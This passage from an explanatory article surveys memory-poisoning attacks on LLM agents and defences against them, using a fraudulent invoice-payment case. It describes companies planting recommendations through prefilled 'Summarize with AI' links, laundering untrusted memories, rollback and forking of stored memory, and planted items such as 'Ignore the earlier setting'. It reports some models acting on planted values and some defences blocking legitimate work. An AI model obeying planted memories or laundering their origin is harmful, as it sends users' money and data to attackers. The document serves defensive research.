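Ω = Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> − Δ<sub>12</sub>

The effect of removing notes is 1 if the payment then goes to the right account and 0 if it doesn't. If the fraud needed both notes, removing either one corrects the payment, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the notes are two copies of the same false number, removing one changes nothing but removing both corrects the payment, and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. So staff who test one note at a time would miss a false number that the agent has copied. In the experiments, removing the planted records corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted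 answers, but Gao and colleagues knew which records to remove. Staff who don't know would have to try combinations, and ten retrieved notes make 45 pairs.

### Planted recommendations

Outside the laboratory, companies have also tried to use memory poisoning for marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

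Companies usually corrupted an assistant's memory through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies tried to store entire advertisements. Website owners don't need any skill to do this, since free tools, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", generate the buttons.

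Microsoft counted only attempts. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. It found no criminals among the senders, but a thief could use the same kind of link. The link has an advantage over a poisoned email because, when a clerk clicks the button, the request reaches the assistant as the clerk's own message. A rule to save only what the user asks for would therefore not block it.

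## Detecting changes to stored memory

An administrator of the invoice agent's database in cloud A can open the files and change a supplier's account number without involving the agent. Running the agent program on a protected machine doesn't prevent this, because storage and search services are usually outside the protected area or only partly inside it, as Forough and colleagues note. The agent therefore has to check whatever the database returns.

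### Keyed hashes and signatures

The simplest check is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key k into the hash of each record. When the agent stores a record, it also stores a tag:

t = HMAC(k, record)

HMAC is a standard way to build a keyed hash from an ordinary one such as SHA-256. When the agent reads the record back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. Without the key k, an administrator who changes the packaging supplier's account from 2093 to 4471, or adds an invented supplier, can't produce a matching tag. The record has to include the supplier's name, or the administrator could copy another supplier's account number and valid tag into the packaging supplier's entry.

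Tagging each record separately doesn't reveal a deletion, because no remaining tag depends on the missing record. It also doesn't reveal when the administrator restores last year's version of a record along with its original tag.

Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also create one, since both require k. If the company's auditors had the key, they could forge the agent's memory. A digital signature avoids this, because the auditors need only the public key to check it. Signatures can also be used to distinguish writers. *MemLineage* (2026) gives the user, the agent and outside tools separate keys for signing memory entries, so a tool's entry can't pass as the user's. But one host program holds all the keys, and an intruder who controls it can sign as any of them.

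*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a signature that covers a hash of the source text, the time, the author and the embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, which the database uses for searching). The agent discards anything unsigned. However, the agent would also sign a poisoned note, so the survey goes too far in presenting this as a way to eliminate database poisoning.

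### Hash chains and Merkle trees

To detect deletions, each hash has to depend on more than one record. In a hash chain, the hash for record number i also covers the previous hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, record<sub>i</sub>)

In a hash chain, removing record 50, swapping it with record 51 or inserting a record between them changes every later hash. The agent must keep the latest hash outside the database, because otherwise the administrator could recompute the whole chain. A keyed chain prevents recomputation, but the administrator can still delete the last ten records, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a storage system for confidential VMs, detects this truncation by separately protecting the number of entries and the positions of the first and last.

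Chains are slow to check. To verify one old record against the latest hash, the agent has to process every record after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash, the root, remains. Here is one for four suppliers:

```
                    Root = H(H12, H34)
                   /                  \
          H12 = H(H1, H2)        H34 = H(H3, H4)
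            /        \             /        \
          H1          H2         H3          H4
      packaging    freight     steel      cleaning
```

The agent keeps only the root. When it looks up the packaging supplier, the database returns the record with H2 and H34. The agent hashes the record to get H1, combines H1 with H2 to get H12, and combines H12 with H34 to get a root. If this matches the root it kept, the record is unchanged.

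Suppose the administrator has changed the account to 4471. The altered record changes H1, and therefore H12 and the root, while H2 and H34 stay the same. The agent refuses the record because the roots don't match. To get it accepted, the administrator would have to find substitutes for H2 and H34 that produce the old root, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, records, so a proof for a million records takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A proof for a billion records would take 960 bytes. When the agent changes a record, it can use the same hashes to compute the new root without relying on the database. If the records are in alphabetical order by supplier, the database can also prove that a supplier has no record by showing the two neighbouring records that its name would fall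 between.

The table assumes that the attacker has no keys and that the agent keeps the Merkle root somewhere safe.

| Method | Edit | Invented record | Deletion | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed hash or signature on each record | caught | caught | missed | missed, unless records carry their position |
| Keyed hash chain | caught | caught | caught, except at the end | caught |
| Merkle tree | caught | caught | caught | caught |

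### Checking before or after the payment

Microsoft builds both structures into its SQL databases, in a feature called ledger. According to Microsoft's *ledger overview*, the database hashes the rows that each transaction changes into a Merkle tree, hashes the transactions into a second tree, and chains the resulting blocks. It can send the latest hash, or digest, to outside storage every 30 seconds. To check for tampering, the customer runs a verification that recomputes the hashes and compares them with the saved digests.

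Microsoft acknowledges that an administrator who controls the machine can still edit the files, and that only verification reveals the edit. Vanhove (2026) complains in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* that many customers set up ledger tables but skip verification. Even if verification runs every night, the agent could read an altered account number in the afternoon and send money to that account. Checking a Merkle proof with each lookup would stop the payment.

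The company should keep the digests where cloud A's staff have no access, such as on a write-once device in its own data centre.

Verification also won't flag an administrator who changes the account number with an ordinary database command. The database hashes that change like any other and keeps the old value in a history table. Someone has to read the history and notice that the change didn't come from the agent. If the agent signs its records, software can detect the change automatically because the signature is missing.

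### Old copies and conflicting histories

If the company's staff discover the fraud and delete the false account number on May 13, the administrator can restore the database that night as it stood on May 12. This rollback attack brings back the false number, and every signature, chain and tree is valid because all of them were genuine a day earlier. An agent that still has the latest root will detect the attack, but one that has just restarted may have no current root to compare with the database, especially if it saved the root on a disk that the administrator also restored.

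In a forking attack, the administrator keeps two versions of the memory. The staff see the corrected version, while the agent continues to receive the false number. Each version has its own consistent sequence of roots, so neither the staff nor the agent will notice the fork until they compare roots.

#### Counters

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but never down. The agent stores the current value with each version of its memory, so if an older copy is restored, its number will be lower than the counter's. Some hardware includes such counters, but *CRISP* (2024) found those in Intel's SGX impractical because of their speed and usage limits, and says the ones in Trusted Platform Modules (separate security chips) wear out quickly. Sommer and colleagues say that confidential VMs have no such counters. They cite an earlier attempt to use SGX counters instead, in which each update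 took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters could wear out within days.

Updating a counter and saving the data are separate steps, and a crash can come between them. *Chimera* (2026) describes how either order can cause a problem. Suppose the counter is at 41. If the agent raises it to 42 and crashes before saving version 42, it restarts with a counter of 42 and data from version 41, which looks the same as an attack. If the agent saves first, an attacker can interrupt it before it raises the counter, make it save several different versions numbered 42, and later choose which one it loads.

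Sommer and colleagues move the counter to an outside service. Their system writes the new version to a spare location, updates the counter and only then switches to the new version. Each update covers a batch of changes to save time, so a forced crash can undo the latest batch, or the last two in the faster mode. The invoice agent should therefore wait for the counter update before it acts on a corrected account number.

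For large files, this protection reduced the drive's writing speed by about 1% and its reading speed by 1% to 19%. On a simulated mail server, with many small files, the system ran at 29% of the speed of an ordinary file system. An agent's notes are more like emails than large files, so the mail server result is probably the better guide.

#### Witnesses and public logs

The company could also store the latest root with an outside witness, such as its payment ledger. After each change, the agent would send the ledger a signed root with a version number, and the ledger would accept only the next number in sequence. Before paying, the ledger could require a Merkle proof of the supplier's account number against that root. A rollback or fork would then fail, provided that every reader checks with the same witness.

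With several witnesses, the company relies less on any one of them. Suppose it has four and requires three signatures on each root. Two conflicting roots with the same version number would need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both.

A transparency log, like the one Agent Name Service uses for registrations, publishes the roots without revealing the records, so readers can check that they all see the same root. *MemMark* (2026) draws on such logs because a record of where a memory came from doesn't help when an attacker controls the copy that contains both the memory and the record.

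| Remedy | What the company must trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the machine | The hardware | The counter wears out or can't move to another machine |
| Outside counter or single witness | Whoever runs it | The agent can't confirm its memory when the service is down |
| Several witnesses | That too few of them collude | Each change waits for several signatures |
| Transparency log | That readers compare what they see | Nobody checks until the money has gone |

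### Backups and copies in several clouds

Restoring a backup after a disk failure looks like a rollback attack. Sommer and colleagues' system rejects any restored copy until a trusted party sets the outside counter to match it. Microsoft's databases accept the restore but label it a new "incarnation", according to Microsoft's *ledger digest management*, and the saved digests show when the restore happened and how far back it went. The stricter approach seems better for bank details, although whoever can approve a restore can also bring back a false account number. The company should require a second person to approve the restore and reapply any corrections made since the backup.

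Microsoft's *Recover ledger database after tampering* recommends restoring the most recent backup that can be verified against the earlier digests. If a company verifies its database only once a quarter, that backup could be months old.

A similar ambiguity arises if the company keeps a second copy of the memory in cloud B. That copy will often be a few seconds behind, and a reader who doesn't know the latest version number can't tell an ordinary delay from a small rollback. Microsoft issues automatic digests only for data that has already reached the second copy, so that a digest never covers a record that a failure could erase, but this leaves the newest records briefly unprotected.

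If the connection between the clouds fails and both copies keep accepting changes, the company ends up with two valid histories even without an attack. The usual solution is to let only one copy accept changes at a time and have the witness record which one. Copies can also help protect against rollback. *Rollbaccine* (2025) intercepts each write to a disk and sends it to other machines, which can repair the disk after a rollback. It works with existing applications, but an attacker who could roll back enough of the machines together would presumably defeat it.

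Moving an agent to another machine also requires care, because the hardware counter stays on the old one. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes transferring the old counter's value and adding it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero. Sommer and colleagues shut down the old machine first and have the trusted party register its replacement, so two copies can't both continue the same history.

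### Searches that leave something out

So far the agent has looked up a supplier by name, but agents often search their memory by meaning. The database turns the query into an embedding and returns the records with the closest embeddings. Suppose the memory holds two genuine notes: "Packaging supplier: new account ending 4471" and a later one from staff, "4471 was a fraud, use 2093". A dishonest database can return the first and withhold the second. The Merkle proof for the first note is still valid because nobody has altered that note.

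The agent would have to compare the question with every record to be sure that nothing closer exists. Large databases don't do this either. Many use a graph in which each record links to similar ones, and the search follows the links towards closer records. This is fast but sometimes misses the best match, even when the database runs it correctly. Researchers therefore try to prove only that the database ran the agreed search correctly on the agreed data.

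The direct way to verify a search is to send the agent every record that the search examined, with Merkle proofs, so that the agent can repeat it. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on embeddings of 3,072 numbers each. One search required 77.61 MB of data, about 120,000 times the 640 bytes for a simple lookup. Embeddings made up 93% of the 77.61 MB.

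Their own system, VIDA, sends short cryptographic commitments in place of the embeddings, plus one combined proof that the database calculated the distances correctly. It also places records that are close in the graph near each other in the tree, so their proofs share more hashes. At the highest accuracy tested, it cut transfer time by 99.2% compared with an earlier system. Over a 40-megabit connection, a search took 0.63 seconds instead of 16.7. But building the index took 5.5 times as long on average, and VIDA relies on an honest owner to build and sign it.

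#### Proofs that keep the data private

If the database belongs to another organisation, its owner may not want to reveal how it is arranged. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces such proofs only when a customer challenges a result. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces them for searches on the more accurate graph-based indexes.

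| System | Records | Numbers per embedding | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | up to 8,192 | 128 | 0.79 s | 144 kB | 8 ms |
| V3DB | up to 65,536 | 256 | 24.2 s | 249 kB | 11 ms |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 16.5 kB | 40 ms |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 16.5 kB | 70 ms |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.7 s | 75.5 kB | 1.94 s |

The larger V3DB test needed 447 GiB of working memory. V3DB also found the closest record in only about half of searches on a standard set of a million image descriptors (lists of numbers that each describe part of an image), while the Atlas settings in the table exceeded 90%. But Atlas's fast results are for short embeddings. In a test of answering questions from text, its most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per search, which would be irritating in a chat but acceptable for a $40,000 payment.

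A valid proof can still accompany a misleading answer. In Avramov and colleagues' method, the proof shows that the search followed the index the provider committed to, but not that the provider built the index properly. A dishonest provider could include the staff's warning but give it no incoming links, so a correct search would never reach it. The proof can also refer to an old version of the data. Qiu and colleagues leave it to the application to establish which version is current, for example through a transparency log.

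The invoice agent may not need any of this. The embeddings for ten thousand notes, at 3,072 numbers each and four bytes per number, take up about 123 MB. The agent could load all the notes and embeddings into its own protected machine, check them once against the latest root and search them there. Either way, it should look up bank accounts by supplier number.

### Encrypting memory for one agent

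In these schemes, the administrator can still read everything. To prevent that, the agent can encrypt its memory with a key that the company releases only to a machine that has passed remote attestation. In Sommer and colleagues' system, the virtual machine generates a key pair when it starts, and the hardware's signed report includes a hash of the public key. The company checks the report, then encrypts the storage key so that only this machine can decrypt it. If the administrator starts a second copy of the virtual machine, that copy has a different key pair and can't decrypt the storage key. The original has to pass the check again after every restart, which took about 188 milliseconds in the experiments.

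The encryption includes a tag like the keyed hash above, so the administrator can't alter a record unnoticed. The administrator can still see file sizes and when the agent reads each file. They can also delete everything and, unless a counter or witness prevents it, restore an old encrypted copy.

Encryption does not help when the agent itself writes the false record, as it did on April 7. Encryption could make the fraud harder to find, because staff who inspected the database from outside would see only scrambled data.

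### What an unchanged record proves

The note "Packaging supplier: new account ending 4471" would pass every check in this section. The checks would show the staff only that nobody had changed the note since the agent stored it on the evening of April 7. The staff still wouldn't know that the number came from a stranger's email, or whether the supplier ever held that account.

Claims about the agent's own actions are easier to test. An attacker might plant a note saying that the agent had already confirmed the new account with the supplier. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) checks such claims against a separate keyed hash chain of the safety-critical actions the agent has taken. The agent may skip a safety step only if the chain shows that the step has already happened, whatever its ordinary memory contains. This would expose a confirmation that the agent never requested. But if the agent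 had sent the request to the address in the fraudster's email, the chain would correctly record that it received a confirmation, even though the reply came from the fraudster.

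## Limiting what untrusted memories can cause

On April 7, the company's software had data showing that the account number ending in 4471 came from an outside email. If it had stored that source with the agent's note, it could have refused to pay the account on May 12 because the number had no better support, without anyone having to decide whether the email looked suspicious.

Several research groups proposed defences in 2026 that limit what an agent can do based on untrusted memories. Software outside the language model labels each memory with its origin when the agent writes it, and every summary of that memory keeps the label. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a password change, the software checks the labels of the memories that led to it and blocks the action if those memories are untrusted. The agent can still use an untrusted memory in other ways. For example, if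 a note says that a supplier has changed banks, the agent can ask the supplier whether this is true.

### How a memory loses its origin

The label has to survive everything that happens to the memory afterwards. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder a memory, so that untrusted content appears to come from a trusted source:

- **Self-summarization.** The agent rewrites the email as a note of its own, as it did on the evening of April 7.
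- **Trusted-tool echo.** The agent passes the false account number to a trusted tool, such as the company's payment formatter. The tool returns the number, which now looks like the tool's own output.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker sends the number in an email, an invoice and a shared document, so that three memories seem to agree.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often ordinary summarizing disguises where a memory came from. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write helpful memories, without telling it to keep track of sources. In one set of tests, outside content appeared as the user's own history or as an established procedure in 99% of the memories. Only 8% of the attacks in that set led to a harmful action, so a company that counted only harmful actions would have missed most of the laundering.

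A summary that leaves a claim out also avoids laundering it, so software that stored nothing would get a perfect score if omissions counted as successes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) therefore sorts the results into memories that omit a claim, memories that keep the limits of its source and memories that give it more authority than the source had.

### Deciding on a payment

Louck's own defence, published in June 2026, is TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"). "Non-malleable" means that rewriting a memory cannot raise its authority. A program called the monitor labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, never by its text. A summary gets the lowest trust level among its sources. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted.

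When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It takes the value that matters for security from the proposed action, such as the account number.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that led to this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. Two are enough to allow the action.
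4. Failing that, it looks for a fresh approval from the user. Each approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once.
5. Without an approval, it refuses.

On May 12, only the note from April 7 supports the proposed account, 4471. The company's supplier register lists 2093, so no trusted source confirms 4471, and the payment waits for a clerk. If the supplier had changed banks, the register and a confirmation from the bank might both show the new account, and the agent could pay without asking anyone. Laundering doesn't help the attacker, because the note keeps the email's label and untrusted copies don't count as trusted sources, however many there are.

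Louck proves three theorems about a simplified model of this system, using a program that explores every state the model can reach. The first (T1) shows that defences can be bypassed if they judge a memory by its content, or by links to its sources that a rewrite can cut. The program found a three-step way past them, in which an untrusted memory is written, paraphrased and then acted on. The second (T2) shows that the system is insecure if the monitor doesn't fix a memory's origin when the memory is written. The third (T3) shows that TMA-NM's rule is sufficient, since none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

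The model has only three memory slots and two sessions. To extend T3 to larger systems, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. The program checked every possible step in the small model, and Louck then argued by hand that none of these steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. The hand argument is convincing because the rule is simple and paraphrasing doesn't change the label, but there is not yet a fully machine-checked proof for systems of any size. T1 is less informative than it sounds, because the attacker in the model can freely rewrite content and links, so a defence that relies only on those was bound to fail.

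### Results against other defences

Louck tested the rule on eight models from six companies. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Following links to the memory's sources | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data flow within one session | 84% | 68% |
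| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The rival defences are Louck's own simplified versions of published ones. The single-session defence assumes that stored memory is clean, so it does exactly as badly as no defence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that this result covers one configuration and doesn't show that every such system would fail. TMA-NM's zero isn't surprising either, because the test gave it correct labels and its rule is deterministic.

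The result for content scoring seems more robust. Louck had a language model rate each memory's maliciousness from 0 to 100 and tried different cut-offs. The strictest cut-off stopped every laundered attack but also prevented the agent from doing any legitimate work. The strictest cut-off that blocked no legitimate actions let 26% of the attacks through. Louck also reproduced Trojan Hippo, a published attack in which a planted memory later makes the agent send private data to an outsider. It succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and just as often against the source-link defence, which had no trusted record to compare the outsider's address with. TMA-NM blocked every attempt.

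### When the label is wrong

All of this depends on the monitor knowing where each memory came from. Louck assumes it does and suggests authenticating each channel with mutual TLS, tokens that work for only one service, or signed replies from tools. These methods identify the sender but provide little information about where the sender got its data. If a clerk copied the number 4471 from the fraudulent email into the supplier register, the register would pass it on over a properly authenticated connection.

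TMA-NM requires two trusted sources partly for this reason. They must have different keys, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data. In a test on three models, Louck let an attacker take over trusted sources:

| What the attacker controls | Sources required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 2 | 0% |
| Two sources that share a domain, with no check for this | 2 | 67% |
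| Two sources that share a domain, with the check | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% |

Checking for a shared domain works only if the company has recorded its dependencies correctly. A supplier register and an accounting system may look independent even when one copies the other every night. Louck recommends requiring three sources for large or irreversible payments, but many companies would struggle to find three for a small packaging supplier.

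Xu and colleagues tested how bad labels affect their own defence. When they forged 10% of the records of user confirmation, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11% of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the origin labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate actions that the user had already confirmed.

People can also defeat the labels by accident. If a clerk pastes the email into a chat with the agent, or clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that contains a hidden request, the text arrives through the user's own channel. A monitor that trusts everything from that channel would accept it. Jiang and colleagues sensibly treat pasted text as untrusted, but a prefilled request may be harder to distinguish from text the user typed.

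### Three related designs

*PerMIT*, *MemLineage* and Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall also base authority on origin. They differ in how they label a summary and in what allows an untrusted value to be used.

| Design | Label on a summary | What permits a payment to an account from an outside email | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | Lowest trust of anything that went into it | Two independent trusted sources or a single-use approval | Wrong origin labels |
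| *MemLineage* | Lowest trust of the sources that influenced it strongly | A source that the company's policy accepts for that field, or the user | Underestimated influence |
| Memory firewall | Lowest trust of the sources behind each claim | A recorded confirmation by the user | Forged confirmations or risk labels |
| *PerMIT* | Always untrusted | Approval of the exact account number for the payment tool | Careless approvals |

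**MemLineage** estimates how much each earlier memory influenced a new one. If w(p, c) is the influence of memory p on summary c, and τ is a threshold, then

risk(c) = max of risk(p) over all p with w(p, c) > τ

Risk runs from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content. An outside source taints every later summary as long as the influence at each step in the chain is above the threshold. If no source's influence is above it, the rule labels the summary trusted. An attacker who can make every influence look weak therefore gets a trusted memory, so it is odd that *MemLineage* calls this default conservative. The company can reverse the default, but this would cause more false alarms.

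Even without such tricks, influence can fall below the threshold in a long chain. In one scenario, the first step has an influence of 0.9 and each later step has 0.7 times the influence of the one before. The fifth step then has an influence of 0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 misses it. The simplest setting avoids this by giving every retrieved memory an influence of 1, but it also taints summaries that barely used the outside source. Louck's 47% comes from a version in which rewriting cuts the links, so it may not apply to that setting.

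*MemLineage* can also repair a payment instead of refusing it. If the agent proposes 4471 and a trusted bill lists 2093, the software substitutes 2093 and continues. In a test with six pairs, each with one banking task and one attack, the undefended agent carried out the attacker's payment once and completed the user's task twice. With repair, it never paid the attacker and completed five of the six tasks. Six pairs are too few for a reliable rate, and the test supplied the trusted bill.

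**The memory firewall** requires more trusted sources for riskier actions. Outside content can justify reading a page, but payments, messages and password changes need the user's confirmation. When Xu and colleagues wrote the origin into the memory's text without enforcing any restrictions, 97% to 100% of attacks still succeeded in synthetic tests on two small models. Enforcement without reliable origin labels blocked legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

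**PerMIT** keeps untrusted text away from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memories. The main model gets only a reference, such as "item 3", which it can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Before the tool runs, the software shows the user the exact value to accept or reject.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design, and the proof checker Lean has verified their core for runs of any length. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool was typed by the user or approved by them for that tool. The second is that if two runs have the same typed input and random choices, and the user sees and decides exactly the same things in both, the main model behaves identically, whatever the hidden memories contain. TMA-NM gives no such guarantee, because untrusted memories can still influence the agent's answers. Both theorems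 assume that the real software matches the formal model.

An approval in *PerMIT* covers a value and a tool, but not the supplier, the amount or the date. If a clerk approves account 4471 for a $50 refund, the agent can later send $40,000 to that account without asking again. TMA-NM's single-use approval would prevent that, but the agent would have to ask for approval more often.

Jiang and colleagues also let language models make the approval decisions. In their tests with Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded. But when the three main models each checked their own agent's requests, they wrongly rejected 9% to 13% of the harmless ones. Two small checking models wrongly rejected 8% to 32%. Nobody has yet searched systematically for attacks that these checkers would accept.

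### Six models with poisoned memories

Studies of these defences mostly measure blocked attacks. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) also measures the defences' drawbacks and how much of the protection comes from the model's own caution.

Six current models each worked as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, handling payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for 20 invented companies. Each run had 135 requests. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 genuine details arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Outside documents also contained 30 planted items per run, or 150 per model over five runs. Ten of the 30 were standing instructions, such as copying material to an outside address. Ten contradicted a value that the user had stated, and ten supplied a value that the user had never given. A request that depended on the planted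 item came 1 to 40 sessions later.

Motwani compared three conditions. In the first, the memories had no labels. In the second, the model could see labels showing whether each memory was trusted, but nothing stopped it from using untrusted ones. In the third, the software around the model also enforced the labels by blocking actions that originated from untrusted memories, giving priority to the user's own values, and asking the user before using an untrusted value in an action. The simulated user always approved correct values and approved planted ones 10% of the time.

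| Model | Planted items saved | Wrong actions, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the differences arose when the models read the documents. The five models other than Llama saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded planted messages ("Ignore the earlier setting"), but they more often saved plain statements that a value had changed. The same caution also kept out genuine information, and GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight real payout accounts that came from outside.

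When the models could see a trusted and an untrusted value side by side and used one, they chose the trusted value in all 990 cases. When only an untrusted value was available for an action, the labels failed with two models. GPT-6.1 Terra used the untrusted value in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used it. The invoice agent has only an untrusted value whenever it deals with a new supplier. A company could rely on visible labels with some models, but an update could change a model's behaviour without warning, so enforcement is safer.

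The planted texts were fixed templates, not adapted to the defence. Motwani points out that adaptive attackers have broken many prompt-injection defences that looked strong in static tests, so the undefended and labels-only figures are lower bounds. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, but the user's decisions do, and a determined attacker would write an email to persuade the clerk as well as the model.

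#### Careless approvals

Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from bad approvals. Motwani varied how often the simulated user approved a planted value:

| Chance of approving a planted value | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Llama's 15% is probably close to the worst case for a user who approves half of the bad requests. The software blocks planted instructions and overrules planted values that contradict the user, which leaves the third of the items where a planted value fills a gap the user left. Approving half of those would give a rate of about 17%. The three careful models are at zero because they never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so the user had nothing to approve. Real clerks with consent fatigue could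 approve more bad requests than this simulated user.

The test also counted only actions as attacks. When the user asked for a draft payment sheet but no payment, several models used untrusted values. Sonnet did so in 74 of 156 cases and Llama in all 171. If a clerk later pays from that sheet, the money goes to the wrong account, and the enforced rules never checked it. A company should show the labels in its drafts too.

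### The cost without an attacker

Motwani repeated the runs without the planted items. The table gives the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, and what happened to the rest under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Enforced | Correct after a confirmation | Detail missing | Model asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
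| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

The identical 86% comes from the design of the test. Each of the 15 genuine outside details required one exchange with the user the first time an action needed it. After that, the software treated the detail as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. Fifteen exchanges in 105 requests is 14%. With 30 such details, the 86% would have fallen to about 71%. The invoice agent might do much better, because a supplier's account number usually stays the same for years. If it made 400 payments a month and ten suppliers were new or had changed banks, it would need to ask the user about only 2.5% of the payments.

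Louck, by contrast, reports that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, the same as an undefended agent. But that figure covers only actions for which two trusted sources had already confirmed the outside value. Louck reports the other legitimate actions separately, and TMA-NM required a one-time approval for each of those. Motwani's workload had no confirming sources, so the user had to confirm every outside detail, and the study counted each request for confirmation as a drawback. If confirmed requests count as successes, Llama's figure rises to 96%. Companies with good supplier registers should expect results closer to Louck's, though Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources exist in practice.

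#### Merging trusted and untrusted notes

The careful models completed fewer requests when labels were shown but not enforced than when they were enforced. With labels only shown, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed just 70% to 75% of requests, because of the way the memory software merged its notes.

Every five sessions, the software merged entries on the same topic, keeping the newest value and the lowest trust level among them. Suppose the manager tells the invoice agent to use account 2093, and a later email contains 4471. The merged entry keeps 4471, labeled untrusted, and the manager's statement is lost. Even when the two values agree, the manager's answer becomes untrusted and expires with the email's copy. The agent then has to ask again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already supplied.

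The rule that a summary takes the lowest trust of its sources stops laundering, but it can also destroy good information. In a more extreme result that Motwani relays from *When Memory Becomes Authority*, agents succeeded at only about 5% of their tasks when every merged memory took the strictest label among its sources. Motwani's enforced condition avoided the damage by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones. Xu and colleagues reduce the damage by labelling each claim separately, so a note can hold a trusted phone number and an untrusted account number.

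Untrusted entries in Motwani's test also expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory, but a supplier's genuine details might expire too before its annual invoice arrives.

#### Other measurements of cost

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker: a filter for suspicious phrases, a check on each message's origin, a model that screened for anomalies before storage, and a model that assessed each memory on retrieval. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased the number of tokens by 4.5%.

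The origin check didn't reduce accuracy, but only because it never blocked anything. The conversations had no origin labels, so the software treated every message as the user's. The retrieval check withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a reviewer found good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Accuracy can hide this problem because most of the missing memories didn't change the answer. But these were questions about conversations, and in a payment task, a missing account number would stop the payment.

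Studies that look at actions find larger drawbacks. Motwani cites work by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%. Motwani also cites a smaller study by Kwon, in which telling a model to distrust its memory prevented wrong decisions only because the model referred every request to a person. Sharing approvals among users could reduce the number each person has to give. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation of 120 users, an item that enough people had approved needed no further confirmation, which reduced the approvals required from each user by 38%. That could work for general knowledge, but a company would be unwise to let strangers approve its suppliers' bank accounts.

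### Repairing a poisoned memory

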